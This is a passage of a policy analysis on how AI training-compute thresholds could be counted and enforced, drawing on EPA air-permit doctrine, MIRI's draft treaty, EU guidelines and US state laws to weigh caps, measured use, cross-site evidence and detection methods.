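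Under its 1989 guidance, EPA may treat a minor permit as void if the owner planned from the start to run at a higher level and took a low limit only to begin building sooner. Loan applications, sales forecasts and statements to investors can show what the owner intended. For example, a data center owner who told lenders to expect 1,000 hours of generator use a year would have trouble explaining a 200-hour limit.

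The third safeguard is the warning in EPA's 2019 memorandum against splitting sites that regulators once counted as one. An owner might have avoided review by offsetting a 60-ton increase in emissions at one site with a 60-ton cut at the other. If the sites were later split, the cut would no longer offset the increase.

All of these safeguards depend on an earlier project, limit or decision to count sites together. An owner who designs two sources from the start has none of these, so only the source test can require them to be counted together.

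### Installed chips, capped chips and measured use

A compute rule would need its own version of potential to emit. Suppose a site has 60,000 H100-equivalents, each of which sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and a rule applies to training runs of 10^26 operations or more. (These figures are invented.) There are three ways to count what the site does in a year:

| What the regulator counts | Training time | Operations | Above 10^26? |
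|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | The full year | 7.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| An enforceable cap | At most 1,000 hours | 8.6 × 10^25 | No |
| Measured use | 300 hours, from records | 2.6 × 10^25 | No |

A regulator can count installed chips before any training starts, using purchase records and an inspection. But this method overstates what most sites do, and here it gives 29 times the measured figure.

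A cap on training corrects this, as the 200-hour limit did for the generators, but it is harder to enforce. A generator's meter runs only when the engine does, and every hour counts equally toward the limit. AI chips may run around the clock serving users, so a meter that records only operating hours can't show whether a site has kept to its cap. The permit would have to define training and require a log of jobs, and the regulator would need some way to verify the log.

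A physical restriction might be easier to check. For example, the operator could agree to slow the connections between machines so much that large training runs become impractical. This would resemble pollution control equipment, which lowers what a source can emit without anyone having to track its operating hours. But it would suit only sites whose ordinary work doesn't need fast connections, and an operator could undo it much faster than a factory could remove a scrubber.

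An annual cap also doesn't suit a threshold on training runs. Air thresholds are in tons per year, so an annual limit matches them. A threshold of 10^26 operations applies to a model, however long the training takes. The site in the example reaches it after about 1,157 hours, so the developer could train for 1,000 hours in one year and the remaining 157 in the next without breaking the cap. Even a rolling 12-month total would not prevent this if the developer paused for long enough. The cap would have to cover the total for each model as well as the hours in a year.

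Measured use avoids both problems because it counts the operations actually used to train a model. It is the fairest method and the natural one for a threshold on training runs. Its weakness is that the count is complete only when training ends. That is early enough if the rule requires tests before the developer releases a model. But if the rule requires security measures or government approval before training begins, the regulator has to rely on the developer's planned figure.

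A developer who aims just below the threshold also leaves little room for plans to change. A run planned at 9.9 × 10^25 operations crosses 10^26 if the developer extends it by 2 percent. A rule could borrow from EPA's inspection policy and require notice at 80 percent of the threshold, or 8 × 10^25 operations. The regulator would then know to watch the run, even though the developer would not yet have the full duties.

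The rule on loosened limits would also work well for compute sites. An operator who wanted to lift a cap on training would first have to meet every requirement they had avoided by accepting the cap. This matters more for chips than for generators, because a site that has kept to its cap for years could still begin a large training run the day after the cap ended.

A developer could also split training into related projects, by training a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, stopping, and then training it further with another 5 × 10^25. Each run is below the threshold, but the finished model has had 1.2 × 10^26 operations of training. A rule could treat the runs as one project because the second starts from the first run's result. That link is easier to establish than a connection between two heaters. EPA's three-year presumption would fit poorly because a developer can continue training an old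 model at any time.

The Southaven dispute shows the risk of exempting temporary equipment. Mississippi allowed turbines to run without a permit for up to 12 months. That is a short part of a power plant's life, but the training run in the earlier examples takes only 29 days. Under a compute rule with the same exemption, a developer could rent a cluster, complete twelve such runs in a row, and return the chips before the rule applied.

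## Proving that separate compute sites work as one

A regulator can apply a distance test with little more than a map, but to apply a functional test, it needs evidence of what happens inside the sites and between them. Most of that evidence belongs to the companies the rule would cover.

Sites A and E in the earlier example are 700 miles apart and train the same model. A regulator who wanted to count them together could look for four kinds of record:

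| Record | What it can show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Who may use which chips, and who directs the work | The developer, its landlords and its cloud providers |
| Chip registers | How many chips each site has, and who owns them | Chip sellers and owners, or a government that requires registration |
| Network records | Which sites exchanged data, when and how much | Site operators and telecom companies |
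| Workload records | Which job each chip worked on, and for how long | Whoever operates the chips, and usually the developer |

Only the workload records show directly that the chips at A and E trained the same model. The other three kinds of evidence show whether the chips could have done so and whether the developer's account is plausible. A log listing the chips each job used, the hours it ran and the model it trained would be enough, if the regulator could trust it. The regulator would not need to read the developer's code or data, which are trade secrets.

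### A pipeline stays where it is

Summit's dedicated pipelines were good evidence of joint work, and they would still be there the following year. A network link is less dependable evidence because the traffic on it can change from one day to the next, even though the cable may stay in the ground for decades. A company that rents capacity can also switch to another route. The traffic is the useful evidence, and it can be inspected later only if someone kept a record of it.

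Operators can keep such records with ordinary tools. *ScaleAcross* (2026), a study of training across several data centers, used open-source software to log delays and traffic on each connection, and matched the logs to training performance. But the researchers were monitoring their own emulated network, so the study shows only what an honest operator could provide. A regulator would need more than that if the operator were dishonest.

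Records from the chips have the same weakness because, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out, they come from hardware that the operator controls. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which reports tests on real machines with eight AI chips each, does find that training is harder to hide when it uses several chips, because the data passing between them forms recognizable patterns.

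A power meter on the cable into the building could be outside the operator's control. Training alternates between computing and exchanging results, which uses less power, so a site's demand rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter that detects training by this pattern. When the operator didn't try to hide, the meter detected at least 96 percent of training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best hiding strategy tested escaped detection over a full day in 13 percent of runs. In small-scale tests, that strategy multiplied the computing needed to train an equally good model by roughly two to four.

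These are strong results, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the meter. Meters at A and E could show that both sites were training, but not that they were training the same model. A regulator applying a functional test would still need the network or workload records to connect them.

### Who should have to prove it

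The developer knows what its chips are doing and the regulator does not, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. But the developer may then have to prove a negative. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) explains that a government can easily demonstrate that it has a certain AI capability, but may struggle to show that it lacks one. Similarly, a company can easily show that A and E work together, but it cannot produce a record of a training run that never happened.

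Harack and colleagues describe three ways inspectors deal with this problem. They start from what the other side has declared, and they look separately for omissions and inconsistencies. They also use the limited supply of a key input such as chips, because the more chips a company can account for, the fewer are left for anything hidden.

Suppose a company controls 240,000 H100-equivalents at five sites, a rule applies to joint workloads of 100,000 or more, and the company says it has none. If it can show that 150,000 of them spent the month serving users, only 90,000 remain, and the regulator doesn't need to know what those did. The company has proved a negative by proving something positive about most of its chips. (This works only if the regulator knows about all the chips. An unregistered sixth site would spoil the sum.)

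EPA's presumption in *Summit*, that linked sites are one source, would be too broad for computing, where nearly all sites are linked. It would be better to base the presumption on size. If one company controls enough chips to cross the threshold, the regulator could presume that the chips work together and let the company use its workload records to show otherwise. If the sites have unrelated owners, the regulator should have to produce evidence that the sites work together, because no owner can say what the others' chips are doing.

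The European Union's AI Act already uses a similar presumption for a different question. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which brings duties to assess and reduce the risks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company may argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Summit's case took nearly five years, and a compute rule could give developers less reason to prolong a dispute by also keeping their duties in force until it is resolved.

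A presumption is easier to justify for deciding who must report or test a model than for punishing someone. If the penalty for secret joint training were prison, most legal systems would expect the government to prove that the training took place.

### How long a determination lasts

A finding that sites work together can remain valid for the whole training run, but the opposite finding is valid only until the next job starts. Annual review would therefore work much better for a register of buildings and chips than for a functional test.

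For the second kind of finding, the regulator could set the interval by how quickly the company could cross the threshold:

seconds to reach the threshold = threshold in operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip)

At the chip speed used in the earlier examples, the company with 240,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, and one with 24,000 would need about four months. A monthly check would be frequent enough to catch the smaller company before it finished, but the larger one would have to submit its workload records about once a week.

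The EU's notification rules depend more on events than on fixed dates. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer estimates a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, the developer must keep monitoring its compute use and notify the Commission when it learns that the total has passed or will pass the threshold. A developer that has persuaded the Commission to exempt a model must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

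A rule on joint workloads could likewise require the developer to list the participating sites before a run starts and to update the list whenever another joins. But a two-week deadline for those updates would be too long. In two weeks, the 80,000 H100-equivalents at site E could perform about 3.9 × 10^25 operations, and a 29-day run would be almost half over. The developer should have to report a new site before it joins. That would add little work, because someone has to plan the connection anyway.

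### MIRI's memory limit

MIRI's draft treaty covered chips "networked to perform workloads together", so it already banned joint training on unregistered chips. But MIRI concedes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". If inspectors found one small group of chips, its owner might claim that it had nothing to do with any other group. Rahman, whose research led MIRI to change the draft, adds that a regulator might not be able to prove that the groups were connected.

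In April 2026 MIRI added a second size limit. A cluster must now register if it has more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), which is the amount 16 H100s have. Memory limits how large a model a cluster can hold, and some chips have a lot of memory relative to their speed, so the original limit let unregistered clusters hold larger models than MIRI had intended.

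The amendment makes inspection easier because an inspector can add up the memory in a room without knowing what the chips are for or which other rooms they communicate with. EPA's quarter-mile limit for oil and gas sites is also easier to check, but it narrows what counts as a single source, whereas MIRI's memory limit brings more clusters under the treaty.

MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters and requires five times as many clusters. Rahman also estimates a fivefold increase in clusters, but a cost increase of roughly 50 percent for a model trained with 10^25 operations. The cost estimates may differ because they refer to models of different sizes. The largest model that one unregistered cluster could hold would shrink from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

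These rough figures all come from a simulator that Rahman built. Its main efficiency estimates are based on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies training in parallel. The scenarios involve models up to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers it a robust finding that developers could cross existing and proposed thresholds using small clusters, but is much less sure of the exact numbers for the largest runs.

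Even if the estimates are right, cost alone would not stop a determined developer. Rahman puts the hardware for a 10^25 run on unregistered clusters at $31 million under the old limit. Half as much again is about $46 million, which a large company or a government could easily afford. The fivefold increase in clusters probably matters more, because each one needs chips, a building and people to maintain it, and any of these could expose the operation. For that reason Rahman recommends combining the memory limit with other safeguards, and rates how well each would work:

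| Safeguard | Against private groups | Against governments |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments, but the reasoning is sensible. Training on scattered chips is less efficient, so it takes more chips, and a registry that tracks most chips makes it hard to gather enough. Whistleblowers are useful because an operation with many sites employs many people. Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. Such a program would be much less useful against a foreign government, whose employees may have no safe way to report.

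Inspections could produce the evidence of joint work that the original ban lacked, because records at one site may lead inspectors to the others. Rahman cites the precedent of nuclear arms control, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's facilities up to 18 times a year. But inspectors have to know where to go, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that undeclared sites become harder to find as training spreads over smaller clusters. It adds that whistleblowers and checks on who has handled each chip could still work.

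Rahman also recommends financial audits of organizations that regulators suspect of buying chips without declaring them. Banks and governments already look for customers who split large payments to avoid reporting rules, and purchases worth tens of millions of dollars leave similar traces. An audit can also uncover common control by showing that one person paid for chips at several apparently unrelated sites.

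### What cloud companies could see

Developers who rent their chips leave records with someone else. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, a paper for the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence, ask whether cloud companies could use those records to recognize a large training run that a customer has divided into smaller jobs. They make five assumptions:

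1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can run the largest training jobs.
2. These companies can measure each job's computing, memory use and data traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
3. They check their customers' identities.
4. They share key facts about large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
5. Developers want to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more would be out of date.

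Seferis and Fist think the second and third assumptions are largely true already, since cloud companies collect most of this information for billing and maintenance. The fourth is only partly true, and would need cooperation between countries. They conclude that if all five hold, detection is "probably both feasible and practical to implement".

Seferis and Fist reach this conclusion by reasoning through scenarios and did not test their approach on real workloads. They also note that the workload records cloud companies have published are not representative of the largest training runs. Nobody therefore knows how many divided runs the approach would miss, or how many ordinary customers it would flag. They accept false alarms in order to catch more real cases, and would have a person inspect each flagged job. That is reasonable when only a few customers can afford such large jobs, but the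 inspections would become expensive under a low threshold.

Seferis and Fist note that their approach would fail if the sites could train almost independently and exchange hardly any data. They thought this unlikely for the largest models, partly because the low-communication experiments they considered involved models of at most a billion parameters. Covenant-72B, the model described earlier that was trained over the internet, is more than 70 times that size. Its sites still exchanged data, so it isn't an example of this failure, but it weakens the argument that low-communication methods work only for small models.

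The approach has two other gaps, both concerning control. It adds up each customer's jobs, so it depends on knowing when two customers are really one. It also helps little when a developer owns its data centers, as Google does, because no outside cloud company keeps the records. The regulator must then rely again on the developer's own logs, or on meters and inspections.

Rahman's doubts about monitoring internet traffic apply less here, because the cloud companies would be examining jobs on their own machines.

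### Counting by model, developer or chip

A regulator could avoid deciding which sites belong together by adding up something else. Three alternatives are available, though each still needs part of the same evidence:

| What the rule counts | What it needs to know about common control | What it needs to know about joint work |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for each model | Who must report when several companies contribute | Which chips contributed to the model |
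| Each developer's total spending or revenue | Which companies belong to the developer | Nothing |
| Every chip | Who really owns or directs the chips | Nothing for registration, but a limit on training runs still needs it |

The EU counts computing by model. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines tell developers to include, as a general rule, all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. One permitted method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. Location isn't part of the calculation, so A and E count in full without a finding that they are adjacent.

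The guidelines also settle several points that a functional definition would have to address. If a developer trains separate copies of a model and merges them, the computing used for all the copies counts. Computing used to generate private training data also counts, even if the developer later discards the data, but computing used for safety tests does not.

Even when compute is counted by model, someone still has to determine which sites worked together, using the developer's own records. The developer has to know which chips contributed, and the Commission has to believe the answer. Estimates are also allowed to be off by 30 percent, so a developer could report 9 × 10^24 operations when it had used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

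Common control also matters when more than one company works on a model. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and a second trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. If the second acts on the first's behalf, all the work counts as one model under the guidelines, and the total of 1.05 × 10^25 is just above the threshold. If the second is independent, it would normally be responsible for the modified model only if it used more than a third as much computing as the original training, and it used 31 percent. Someone therefore has to decide whether the second company is really independent, much as EPA did with the landfill and the gas plant. When a group trains a model together, the coordinator is usually responsible under the guidelines, but this is decided case by case.

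California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also starts from the model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it covers anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the threshold, so the duty falls on the developer, not the owner of the chips. The threshold is 10^26 operations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure and expressly includes later modifications of a model.

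New York first tried counting by developer. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original law covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. That total doesn't depend on how far apart the sites are or whether they work together, because a dollar spent at A counts the same as a dollar spent at E. The amended law, like California's, instead identifies large developers by revenue, with a threshold of $500 million a year.

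Revenue is easier to check than computing, but it is a poor substitute because a new company with wealthy investors could train a very large model before selling anything. Counting by developer relies more on common control than the other approaches do, since a company could otherwise divide its revenue among subsidiaries. Both states therefore include the revenue of a developer's affiliates. That works well for ordinary corporate groups, but independent companies that train a model together would each have a separate revenue total.

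Registering every chip would remove the need for a cluster threshold, which has become more attractive as training spreads across more sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run on 100,000 H100s at 20 data centers with 5,000 each, which a regulator watching only the largest sites would miss. A full register would include all 20 and give the regulator a total to check against the chips a company has accounted for.

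A register is also the hardest of the three to build. Rahman notes that chips now in use lack the features needed to prove their location, and that most can't be upgraded, so any register based on such features would have gaps until the existing chips wore out. Governments may also refuse to disclose where their military chips are, which Harack and colleagues treat as a trade-off between openness and security. Even a complete register would record only owners and locations. It would list the chips at A and E under the same company, but if the company rented them out, the regulator would need the contracts to learn who was using them and the workload records to learn whether they were training one model or two.
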